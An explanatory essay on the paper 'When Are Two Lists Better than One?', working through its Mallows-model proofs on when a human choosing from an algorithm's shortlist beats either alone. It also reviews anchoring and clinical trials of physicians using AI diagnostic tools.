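# Kate Donahue's "When Are Two Lists Better than One?": when a human choosing from an algorithm's shortlist beats either alone

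## The question and the model: an algorithm shortlists, a human chooses

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, study a common way of splitting a decision between a machine and a person, in which an algorithm cuts a long list of options to a short one and the person picks from it. Their motivating example is a doctor, Alice, who has to put one of n possible labels on a medical record. Alice and a machine learning tool can each rank the labels from most to least likely, and each sometimes ranks a wrong label first. The tool works from large stores of data and Alice from conversations with the patient, so their rankings often differ a little. The tool shows Alice its top k labels and she chooses one. The question is which k gives her the best chance of choosing the right label.

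At k = 1, Alice can only choose the label the algorithm ranked first, so the algorithm is working alone. At k = n, the algorithm removes nothing, so Alice is working alone. For any k in between, the algorithm may drop the correct label, and then Alice cannot choose it. It may also drop a wrong label that she would otherwise have picked. It is not obvious in advance which happens more often, or whether any middle value of k beats both extremes.

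Many other decisions follow this pattern. A navigation app offers a driver three routes out of thousands. Donahue (2023) describes a hiring manager who has 500 applications and time for ten interviews. The hiring example comes from a plain-language summary with the same title as the paper, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

Donahue did the work at Google while a doctoral student at Cornell University; Gollapudi and Kollias are both at Google. They posted the paper in August 2023. The published version, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2024), came out the following March in the proceedings of AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, whose organisers selected it for an oral presentation. Donahue's doctoral adviser was Jon Kleinberg. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Kate Donahue* profile page, Donahue then held a postdoctoral position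 at MIT with Manish Raghavan and starts at Illinois as an assistant professor in summer 2026. The faculty list of the university's Siebel School of Computing and Data Science now includes Donahue under that title. Kleinberg and Raghavan's earlier work on rankings is the closest to this paper in method.

### What the pair has to beat

Donahue and colleagues test for complementarity, which requires the human and algorithm together to pick the best item strictly more often than either does alone. They take the idea from Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), who noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that much of the research on human-AI teams showed only that the team beat the human alone, which is the easier half of the test. In one experiment they cite, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with an AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. The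 team did not beat the AI in any of the earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues tabulated.

The harder half of complementarity, beating the algorithm alone, may not matter if no one could really let the algorithm decide by itself. Donahue and colleagues concede that in medicine a tool could not realistically force a label on Alice. A hospital might therefore reasonably care only about whether Alice does better with the tool than without it. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) use a weaker test of this kind, which they call uplift, in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, a follow-up that Donahue co-wrote. Proving complementarity is still more informative, since any pair that achieves it also improves on the human alone.

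### How the shortlist works, and what it leaves out

The items, in their true order from best to worst, are x1, x2, ..., xn. The algorithm ranks them with some errors and shows the human the first k items in its ranking. The human also ranks the items with some errors, and picks the shortlisted item that is highest in the human's own ranking. The pair succeeds if that item is x1.

Suppose there are three labels, x1 is the correct one, and k = 2. The algorithm ranks the labels x1, x3, x2 and Alice ranks them x2, x1, x3. Alone, Alice would choose x2 and be wrong. Given the algorithm's shortlist of x1 and x3, she chooses x1. If the algorithm instead ranks the labels x2, x3, x1, the shortlist leaves out x1, so Alice cannot choose it, whatever her medical skill.

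Several assumptions keep this simple enough to analyse:

- Only x1 counts. Picking the second-best item is as bad as picking the worst. This suits a diagnosis with one right answer better than it suits a choice of restaurant, and Donahue lists finding a merely "good" item as a possible extension.
- The human cannot look beyond the shortlist. Donahue and colleagues justify this by limited attention: there may be far too many items for a person to consider.
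- The number k is fixed. The algorithm shows two labels (say) whether it is nearly certain or close to guessing. Researchers in the neighbouring field of conformal prediction instead adjust the set, for example so that it contains the best item with high probability.
- The two agents share one true order. Their rankings differ because of noise, and never because they disagree about what makes an item good. Song and colleagues keep the same shortlist procedure and drop this assumption.
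- There is no discussion. Alice cannot tell the tool what the patient said, and the tool cannot tell Alice that a third label only just missed the list.

The appeal to limited attention fits a little awkwardly with the benchmark, which assumes that a human working alone ranks all n items. Alice can presumably do that with a dozen labels, but the manager can't do it with 500 applications, so the "human alone" figure assumes an ability that no real manager has. If anything, this makes the test too hard for the pair.

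Donahue and colleagues also mention other ways of combining two rankings. The human and the algorithm could vote, perhaps with more weight for the one with more expertise. The human could read down the algorithm's list and stop at a personal favourite, or stop with some fixed probability after each item. Or the two could exchange information over several rounds and revise their rankings as they go. The researchers set these schemes aside because they are generally more complicated and many require the human to consider more than k items. That is reasonable for a first model, though some of these schemes look closer to how a person works with a chatbot than a single fixed shortlist does.

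In the results, "human" means whichever agent chooses last, and the mathematics doesn't require that agent to be a person. Donahue and colleagues point out that the two agents could be a pair of recommendation algorithms or successive committees.

### The Mallows model

To calculate anything, one needs to say how the errors arise. The proofs use the Mallows model, a probability distribution over rankings that dates from 1957. It depends on counting inversions, which are pairs of items that a ranking puts in the wrong order. The probability of a ranking π is

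P(π) = exp(−φ × inversions in π) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible rankings, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number φ is the accuracy parameter. It is greater than zero, and the larger it is, the more steeply the probability falls with each mistake. It is convenient to write q for exp(−φ), since each further inversion then multiplies the probability by q.

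With three items there are only six rankings:

| Ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Weight | Probability at φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | none | 1 | 48.6% |
| x1, x3, x2 | x2 and x3 | q | 17.9% |
| x2, x1, x3 | x1 and x2 | q | 17.9% |
| x2, x3, x1 | x1 and x2, x1 and x3 | q² | 6.6% |
| x3, x1, x2 | x1 and x3, x2 and x3 | q² | 6.6% |
| x3, x2, x1 | all three | q³ | 2.4% |

The weights add up to Z = 1 + 2q + 2q² + q³, which factorises as (1 + q)(1 + q + q²). An agent working alone succeeds when x1 comes first. That happens in the top two rows, whose combined weight is 1 + q. Dividing by Z cancels the common factor and leaves

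P(x1 first) = 1 / (1 + q + q²).

With three items, an agent with φ = 1 (q ≈ 0.368) finds the best one 66.5% of the time. At φ = 2 this rises to 86.7%, and as φ approaches zero it falls to one in three, the same as random guessing. So if Alice and the tool both have φ = 1 and there are three labels, complementarity means that together they find the best label more than 66.5% of the time.

The formula extends to longer lists. Putting item xj first creates j − 1 inversions, one for each better item now below it, and doesn't affect how the other items are ordered relative to one another. The chance that xj comes first is therefore proportional to qʲ⁻¹, and for x1 it equals 1 / (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

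At φ = 1, the agent's success rate drops from 66.5% with three items to 63.2% with ten, then barely changes as more items are added, because the model makes it extremely unlikely that a poor item reaches the top, however many poor items there are. An agent with φ = 1 would therefore pick the best of 500 applicants about as reliably as the best of ten, which is hard to believe of any hiring manager. It seems safest to read φ as a measure of accuracy for a list of a given length, and to be wary of using the same value for short and long lists.

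The Mallows model also does not account for how much better one item is than another. Swapping x1 with x2 creates one inversion, and so does swapping x2 with x3, so the model gives the two swaps equal probability. But if the top two diagnoses are easy to confuse and the third is plainly wrong, a real doctor would make the first swap much more often.

### The random utility model

In the random utility model, each item has a true value, and each agent sees that value plus random noise, which Donahue and colleagues draw from a normal distribution. The agent sorts the items by these noisy values, so it often swaps items that are close in value but rarely those that are far apart.

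The random utility model is more realistic about near-ties but much harder to prove things about, so Donahue and colleagues prove their theorems for the Mallows model and use simulations to check whether the same patterns appear under random utility. A result that appears in both is more likely to hold for shortlists in general, though the simulations cover only the settings the researchers chose.

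### The same rankings with rivals in place of partners

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, had already used these two models to study competition between two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rely on its own human evaluator or on a ranking from an outside vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

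Kleinberg and Raghavan found that better information can leave everyone worse off. Under the Mallows model, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm should rationally adopt regardless of what its rival does, even though the two firms together would have hired better people if both had used humans. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second must take the next name on the same list. An independent ranking of equal accuracy would serve it better. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. Under these conditions, the committee should hire its first choice, then meet again the next day and draw up a new list for the second post.

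The harm need not be large. In one example they computed, with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average value of about 0.551 when all use the algorithm and 0.552 when all use humans. (They write the Mallows formula differently; an accuracy of 2 in their notation is a φ of about 0.69 here.) Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) have since bounded the harm in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. If no candidate has negative value and, roughly, every source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, then firms that each pursue their own interest still secure at least half of the best achievable total, however many firms there are.

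The choice of noise also matters. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if the noise in a random utility model follows a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but skewed, sharing an algorithm does no harm of this kind, because an independent ranking gives the second firm no advantage. Gumbel noise is a standard assumption in the field, and Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) adopt it for a later model of hiring in *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information*. A result that holds in both the Mallows model and one random utility model may therefore not hold in other random utility models.

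Alice and her tool cooperate rather than compete. The tool shortlists items and Alice chooses one, with the shared goal of picking x1. A second, independent ranking is still valuable in this setting. Under the Mallows model, Donahue and colleagues prove that two equally accurate agents always achieve complementarity with a shortlist of two if there are at least three items to start from and no anchoring, meaning that the algorithm's order does not pull the human's own ranking towards it.

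## The case for pairing: independent errors can cancel

To prove that two equally accurate agents do better together, Donahue and colleagues look only at cases where the human changes the result. In a good event, the human picks x1 from the shortlist although the algorithm ranked another item first. In a bad event, the algorithm ranked x1 first but the human picks another item. The pair beats the algorithm exactly when good events are more probable in total than bad ones. Because the two agents are equally accurate, a pair that beats the algorithm also beats the human, so this comparison is enough to establish complementarity.

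### Matching good events with bad events

The proof pairs every good event with a bad one. Donahue and colleagues illustrate this with three labels, of which x1 is correct, and a shortlist of two. Suppose the algorithm ranks the labels x3, x1, x2 and Alice ranks them x2, x1, x3. The shortlist contains x3 and x1, and Alice picks x1. This is a good event because the algorithm alone would have picked x3. Swapping x1 and x3 in both rankings gives x1, x3, x2 for the algorithm and x2, x3, x1 for Alice. The shortlist contains the same two labels, but Alice now picks x3, when the algorithm alone would have been right.

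Swapping the names of x1 and whichever item the algorithm ranked first turns any good event into a bad one, because the algorithm's first choice becomes x1 and the human's pick becomes the other item. Swapping x1 with the item the human wrongly picked turns the bad event back into its good partner. Good and bad events therefore match one to one. This is Lemma 1 of the paper, and it holds for any shortlist shorter than the full list and any pattern of errors.

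Agents who rank at random gain nothing from pairing, because all combinations of rankings are equally probable and so good and bad events balance exactly. Otherwise, the result depends on whether good events tend to be more probable than the bad events they are matched with.

### Two equally accurate agents

Equally accurate agents have the same q (the Mallows model's penalty for each inversion), so an extra inversion lowers the probability by the same factor whether it is in the human's ranking or the algorithm's. One can therefore compare a good event with its bad partner just by counting the total inversions in both rankings.

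In a good event with k = 2, the algorithm puts x1 on the shortlist but not first, so x1 is second, directly below some worse item xj. Swapping the two corrects their order and affects no other pair of items. The algorithm's ranking therefore has exactly one fewer inversion in the bad event, which on its own would make the bad event more probable.

Swapping x1 and xj in the human's ranking makes up for this. The human picked x1 over xj, so x1 is higher in the human's ranking, say by d places. Moving x1 down d places takes it past d items that are all worse than it is, which adds d inversions. Moving xj up into x1's old place takes it past the d − 1 items in between, which removes at most d − 1 inversions. The swap therefore adds at least one inversion to the human's ranking, so the bad event has at least as many inversions in total as the good event and can't be more probable.

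The last step is to find one good event that is strictly more probable than its partner. Donahue and colleagues consider the case where the algorithm ranks the worst item first and x1 second, while the human ranks x1 first and the worst item last. The swap adds 2n − 3 inversions to the human's ranking and removes one from the algorithm's. This is a net increase when there are three or more items, which completes the proof of Theorem 1.

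With three labels there are only six good events, so one can check them all. In this table, each weight is the product of the weights of the two rankings:

| Good event: algorithm / Alice | Weight | Bad partner: algorithm / Alice | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2, x1, x3 / x1, x2, x3 | q | x1, x2, x3 / x2, x1, x3 | q |
| x2, x1, x3 / x1, x3, x2 | q² | x1, x2, x3 / x2, x3, x1 | q² |
| x2, x1, x3 / x3, x1, x2 | q³ | x1, x2, x3 / x3, x2, x1 | q³ |
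| x3, x1, x2 / x1, x2, x3 | q² | x1, x3, x2 / x3, x2, x1 | q⁴ |
| x3, x1, x2 / x1, x3, x2 | q³ | x1, x3, x2 / x3, x1, x2 | q³ |
| x3, x1, x2 / x2, x1, x3 | q³ | x1, x3, x2 / x2, x3, x1 | q³ |

Five of the six rows cancel exactly, so the whole benefit comes from the fourth. In that row, the algorithm ranks the worst label first, and Alice, who ranks all three labels correctly, fixes the mistake. The matching harm would require Alice to rank all three labels in reverse, which is much rarer. When the algorithm only swaps x1 and x2, Alice doesn't help on balance because she is just as likely to make the same swap.

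When Alice and the tool both have φ = 1, good events have a total probability of 18.64% and bad events 15.87%. The pair finds the right label 69.3% of the time, compared with 66.5% for either alone. With ten labels and the same φ, the success rate rises from 63.2% to 67.9%. The gains are modest, but Alice only has to compare two options to get them.

The proof relies on k = 2 because x1 could be several places down a longer shortlist, and the swap might then remove several inversions from the algorithm's ranking. Later work extends the theorem to longer shortlists. Donahue and colleagues point out that the argument also works beyond the Mallows model, for any distribution of errors under which a bad event is never more probable than its good partner.

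### When one agent is more accurate

In practice, the human and the algorithm are rarely equally accurate. For three items and a shortlist of two, one can calculate the effect of this difference exactly. Let a = exp(−φ_a) and h = exp(−φ_h), where φ_a and φ_h are the accuracy parameters of the algorithm and the human.

The algorithm lists x1 and x2 with probability 1 / (1 + a + a²), and x1 and x3 with probability a / (1 + a + a²). Otherwise it drops x1. Faced with x1 and x2, the human picks x1 with probability 1 / (1 + h). Faced with x1 and x3, the human does so with probability (1 + 2h) / [(1 + h)(1 + h + h²)]. Multiplying and adding gives

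P(pair picks x1) = [1 + a(1 + 2h) / (1 + h + h²)] / [(1 + a + a²)(1 + h)].

The formula is not symmetric in a and h, and some examples show how much the order of the two agents matters:

| Agent that makes the shortlist, alone | Agent that chooses, alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| 66.5% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| 50.6% | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| 78.6% | 50.6% | 61.1% |
| 100% | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| 66.5% | 100% | 91.0% |

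If one agent is right 78.6% of the time and the other 50.6%, the pair does better when the more accurate agent chooses from the other's shortlist, but that agent would do better still working alone. Donahue and colleagues prove in Lemma 4 that, with three items and a shortlist of two, the more accurate agent should always choose. The printed lemma reverses the inequality and has the more accurate agent making the shortlist, but its proof and the surrounding explanation support having that agent choose.

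The human's accuracy matters more than the algorithm's because the algorithm only has to keep x1 on the shortlist, which even a mediocre one does fairly well. At φ_a = 1 it drops x1 only 9.0% of the time, so further improvement soon brings diminishing returns. A better algorithm also makes the human's choice harder. A perfect algorithm always lists x1 with its closest rival, x2, and a human with φ_h = 1 then picks x2 more than a quarter of the time.

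Complementarity is still possible when the human and the algorithm differ in accuracy. By Lemma 2, a more accurate human gains from any algorithm whose φ_a is at least φ_h/1.3 and at least φ_h − 0.3. When the algorithm is more accurate, the gap must be much smaller. For φ_h up to 1, Lemma 3 guarantees complementarity if φ_a is at most 1% higher than φ_h, though the proof uses 10%, which the formula confirms. The lemma rules out complementarity when φ_a is at least 1 and exceeds φ_h by 0.15 or more. The formula puts the limit on this gap at about 0.144 at any level of accuracy.

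A human who is right 66.5% of the time gains from working with algorithms that are right between 58.7% and 70.4% of the time. For a human who is right 95.0% of the time, the range is only 92.3% to 95.2%, so an expert needs an algorithm of nearly equal accuracy. Even within these ranges, a pair choosing among three items never beats its better member by more than about 2.8 percentage points.

In Donahue and colleagues' simulations of the random utility model, with ten items and a shortlist of two, equally accurate agents also achieved complementarity at every noise level plotted. The zone of complementarity again extended further on the side where the human was more accurate. Equally accurate agents also achieve complementarity under Gumbel noise, which removed the harm from sharing an algorithm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model. For example, if Gumbel noise leads each agent to rank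 x1, x2 and x3 first with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the pair picks x1 65.7% of the time, compared with 60% for either agent alone.

### Evidence from experiments with people

In the plain-language summary of December 2023, Donahue concluded from the asymmetry that complementarity will probably be "extremely hard to achieve" in many of the settings that use algorithms, because the algorithms already outperform people there.

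Experiments up to that time are broadly consistent with this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of whichever was better, people or AI, by 0.23. They beat both by 0.46 on average where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better.

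Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy of 73%. When classifying images of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the pair did better than either alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers.

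This evidence supports Donahue's conclusion more than it supports the model behind it. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, as Alice does, but in most of the decision tasks the AI gave a complete answer instead of a shortlist. With only two possible labels, as for the hotel reviews, a shortlist of two would leave nothing out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but in the model Alice just applies her own ranking. The nine-point gain on birds is also much larger than the three-item formula allows, possibly because people who receive advice can still give an answer that the AI missed, whereas Alice must choose from the shortlist.

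Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The new analysis has weaknesses (the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage), but it gives little reason to think that better AI has solved the problem.

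People also gained more from AI that outperformed them than from AI that did not. The formula produces the same pattern. A chooser who alone is right 50.6% of the time gains over ten percentage points from a tool that is right 78.6% of the time, but the pair still does far worse than the tool alone.

Some of the shortfall may be due to how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to overrule the AI. Among experiments in which the AI explained its answers, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by about 0.30 with feedback and fell short by 0.31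 without it. However, the 0.30 estimate is very uncertain, and no experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

### Doctors with a list of diagnoses

A trial with doctors comes much closer to Alice's situation. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model specialised for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. Two of the trial's twenty general physicians worked on each case. Both first wrote a ranked list of up to ten diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list using search engines and standard references. The other could also question AMIE, starting with a suggested request for its ten most likely diagnoses. Specialists who knew the answers judged the lists.

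| | Correct diagnosis ranked first | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians unaided | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians with search | 24.3% | 44.4% |
| Physicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.7% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

McDuff and colleagues emphasise the right-hand column, where AMIE helped considerably more than search did. The left-hand column is more relevant to complementarity, because Alice has to settle on one label. In that column, AMIE helped barely more than search did, and the physicians' first choices were right less often than AMIE's own. In Donahue and colleagues' terms, bad events were more common than good ones by four percentage points. There were many opportunities for good events, because in almost 30% of cases AMIE had listed the correct diagnosis but not ranked it first.

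AMIE was nearly twice as accurate as the unaided physicians by this measure, so the theory would predict this result. But the trial is not a clean test of the theory. The physicians could give diagnoses that AMIE had not listed, asked it about three questions per case on average, and saw images and tables that it did not. McDuff and colleagues think the physicians tended to stick to their own first lists, perhaps because the trial made them write those lists before seeing AMIE's.

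The physicians still had something to add. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases and had five language models diagnose the same cases. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician had included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. When both were wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong answer. This is close to the independence that Theorem 1 assumes.

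Zöller and colleagues merged the physician's and model's lists instead of letting the physician choose from the model's list. Their scoring rule gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to sources that had been more accurate on other cases. Adding a single physician improved the results of every model, although physicians were on average less accurate than four of the five. The improvement was smallest for the best model, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier, so physicians would probably add less to a current one. Still, a less accurate partner can evidently contribute useful knowledge even when letting that partner make the final choice would be a mistake.

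## The case against pairing: anchoring and shared errors

The physicians and language models in Zöller and colleagues' data diagnosed each case separately. In practice, a doctor may see the tool's answer before settling on one, and may rely on the same test results as the tool. Donahue and colleagues give both as reasons why the errors of a human and an algorithm might not be independent. If Alice reads the tool's ranking before forming her own, she may anchor on it. If she and the tool share a source of information, whatever misleads one, such as a contaminated blood sample, will probably mislead the other.

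### Anchoring in the Mallows model

To add anchoring, Donahue and colleagues count both the inversions in the human's ranking π and the pairs on which it differs from the algorithm's, and take a weighted average of the two counts:

distance of π = (1 − w) × d(truth, π) + w × d(algorithm's ranking, π)

Here d is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, and w is the anchoring weight, from 0 to 1. The probability of π is proportional to exp(−φ_h × distance). The human's errors are independent of the algorithm's when w = 0, while at w = 1 the human treats the algorithm's order as the truth and makes random errors around it.

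Suppose there are three labels, φ = 1 for both agents, and the tool ranks the labels x2, x1, x3. Without anchoring, Alice prefers x1 to x2 73.1% of the time, so she usually corrects the mistake. At w = 0.5, the true ranking and the tool's ranking influence her equally, and she prefers x1 50% of the time. At w = 1, she does so 26.9% of the time. If the tool instead ranks all three labels correctly, she prefers x1 to x2 73.1% of the time for any w. In this model, anchoring therefore makes Alice worse at correcting the tool's mistakes but no better at accepting its correct answers.

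### Why full anchoring always hurts

Theorem 2 of the paper states that at w = 1 the pair always picks x1 less often than the algorithm alone, for any shortlist shorter than the full list and however accurate the two agents are. (The shortlist needs at least two items, or the pair is just the algorithm.)

The proof reuses the swap from Theorem 1, which turns each good event into a bad one by exchanging x1 and the algorithm's first choice, xj, in both rankings.

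1. At w = 1, the probability of the human's ranking depends only on how many pairs it orders differently from the algorithm's. Exchanging the same two names in both rankings leaves that number unchanged, so the human's ranking is exactly as probable in the bad event as in the good one.
2. In the good event, the algorithm ranks x1 in some lower place i. Moving x1 up to first place takes it past i − 1 worse items and removes i − 1 inversions. Moving xj from second place down to place i takes it past i − 2 items and adds at most i − 2 inversions. The algorithm's ranking therefore has at least one fewer inversion in the bad event, which makes it more probable.
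3. Every bad event is thus more probable than its good partner, and the pair loses more than it gains.

Without anchoring, the whole benefit in the three-label example came from Alice correcting the tool when it ranks the labels x3, x1, x2. This good event has weight q², and the bad event paired with it has weight q⁴. At w = 1, Alice's correct ranking counts as two disagreements with the tool, and the weights become q⁴ for the good event and q³ for the bad one, which makes the bad event more likely.

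A fully anchored human picks the algorithm's first item most often, its second item less often, and so on down the shortlist. The pair's success rate is therefore a weighted average of the chances that the algorithm has put x1 first, second, third and so on. The first chance is the largest, so any weight on the others brings the pair's success rate below that of the algorithm alone. With three labels and φ = 1, the algorithm puts x1 first 66.5% of the time and second 24.5% of the time. Alice overrules its first choice 26.9% of the time, with no information of her own, and the pair's success rate falls to 55.2%.

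### Partial anchoring and the length of the list

Few people would ignore their own knowledge completely, so the values of w between 0 and 1 matter more in practice. For three labels, a shortlist of two and φ = 1, one can calculate them exactly:

| Anchoring weight w | Good events | Bad events | Pair picks x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.6% | 15.9% | 69.3% |
| 0.2 | 16.5% | 16.2% | 66.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | 16.9% | 62.4% |
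| 1 | 6.6% | 17.9% | 55.2% |

Either agent alone is right 66.5% of the time, and the pair's accuracy falls to that level when w reaches about 0.22. Bad events become only slightly more common as w rises. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from good events becoming rarer, because Alice catches fewer of the tool's mistakes.

Donahue and colleagues simulated longer shortlists drawn from five items, with two equally accurate agents and an anchoring weight w of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. With some anchoring, the pair achieved complementarity only if w was fairly small, the shortlist was short, or both. They conclude that the best shortlist for an anchored human may contain a single item, which amounts to letting the algorithm decide. At full anchoring, with five items and φ = 1, the success rate falls from 63.6% for a list of one to 52.8% for a list of two and 46.8% for all five, because each extra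 item gives the human another way to depart from the algorithm's first choice without any new reason to do so.

The random utility simulations gave a similar pattern. In these, anchoring shifts the human's estimate of an item's value towards the value associated with the rank the algorithm gave it. For example, if the algorithm wrongly ranks x3 first, Alice's estimate of x3 moves towards the value of x1.

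### Correlated errors and added noise

Correlated errors only partly explain why pairing does harm in Theorem 2. A fully anchored human in this model is a noisy copy of the algorithm. If Alice's list were always identical to the tool's, she would always pick its first choice, and the pair would do exactly as well as the tool. Correlation can therefore remove the gain from pairing, but the loss comes from the random errors that Alice adds. If her φ_h is 2 instead of 1, she copies the tool more faithfully, and at w = 1 the pair's success rate rises from 55.2% to 61.5%. At φ_h = 4 it is 65.8%, almost the same as the tool's.

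Donahue and colleagues name shared information as a cause of correlated errors but do not model it separately. Suppose that in half of all cases Alice and the tool rely on the same evidence and produce identical rankings, and in the other half their rankings are independent. Each is still right 66.5% of the time alone. The pair is right 66.5% of the time in the first half and 69.3% in the second, or 67.9% overall. Increasing the share of identical rankings shrinks the gain but never produces a loss. Real cases would not divide so neatly, but shared evidence seems a much milder problem than the theorem suggests.

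The anchoring formula also makes a questionable assumption about people. Its two weights add up to one, so Alice can give more weight to the algorithm's ranking only by giving less to the truth. If she instead keeps all her own knowledge and adds the algorithm's ranking with equal weight, the distance becomes d(truth, π) + d(algorithm's ranking, π). With three labels and φ = 1, the pair then picks x1 72.5% of the time, which is better than with independent rankings, because she is using the algorithm's ranking as extra evidence. So seeing that ranking need not be harmful in itself. The harm in the model comes from Alice giving up some of what she knows in exchange, and experiments are needed to find out whether people do this.

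### People who see the AI's answer first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's assessment and could revise their answers.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. The software displayed a flag whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%, so comparing findings just below and just above that threshold helps isolate the flag's effect. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported 20% of findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while those who diagnosed first reported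 25% and 40%. A tiny difference in the AI's confidence can't justify a jump of 28 percentage points, so this looks like real anchoring.

Seeing the AI's assessment from the start did little harm on average, however. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings on which they expected experts to agree most. When the AI was wrong about these, the radiologists who saw its assessment from the start were right 62% of the time and those who diagnosed first 66%. When the AI was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. The AI was right about 94% of all findings, so small gains on many findings roughly balanced larger losses on a few. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the assessment from the start and 90% for the others, a difference too small for the experiment to establish.

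Diagnosing first kept the radiologists' judgments independent, but they then made almost no use of the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 provisional answers, and when the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer about 95% of the time.

In a larger trial with a language model, physicians did, if anything, better when they saw the AI's answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 with instructions for collaborating on diagnosis. Graders scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps.

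| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians who answered, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

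In both trials the AI was more accurate than the people, so those who relied on it more were usually moving towards the right answer. The anchoring formula leaves out this benefit because it makes Alice no better at accepting a correct ranking. It therefore underestimates how well people do on average when they see good advice first. But neither group of physicians outscored the AI, so the trial gives no evidence of complementarity.

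### When the advice is wrong

The formula better describes cases where the AI is mistaken. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. That group's first-choice diagnoses were correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with unaltered recommendations. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, accuracy on the altered ones fell by almost 30 percentage points. Some physicians may not have seen the errors, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM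 Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show that bad advice is worse than none. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the no-AI baseline.

Expertise reduces anchoring but doesn't eliminate it. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In the model, greater accuracy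 would only make a fully anchored human copy the algorithm more closely. The experts sometimes resisted wrong suggestions, which suggests that their anchoring weight was below 1, and probably lower than the novices'.

Both the Pakistani trial and the mammogram experiment used far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. The *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), on complex kidney cases, found that AI advice rarely turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. Clinicians with AI had the correct diagnosis among their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without it, so the advice helped much more than it harmed. But clinicians with AI still scored almost 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5 alone, which scored 77.1%.

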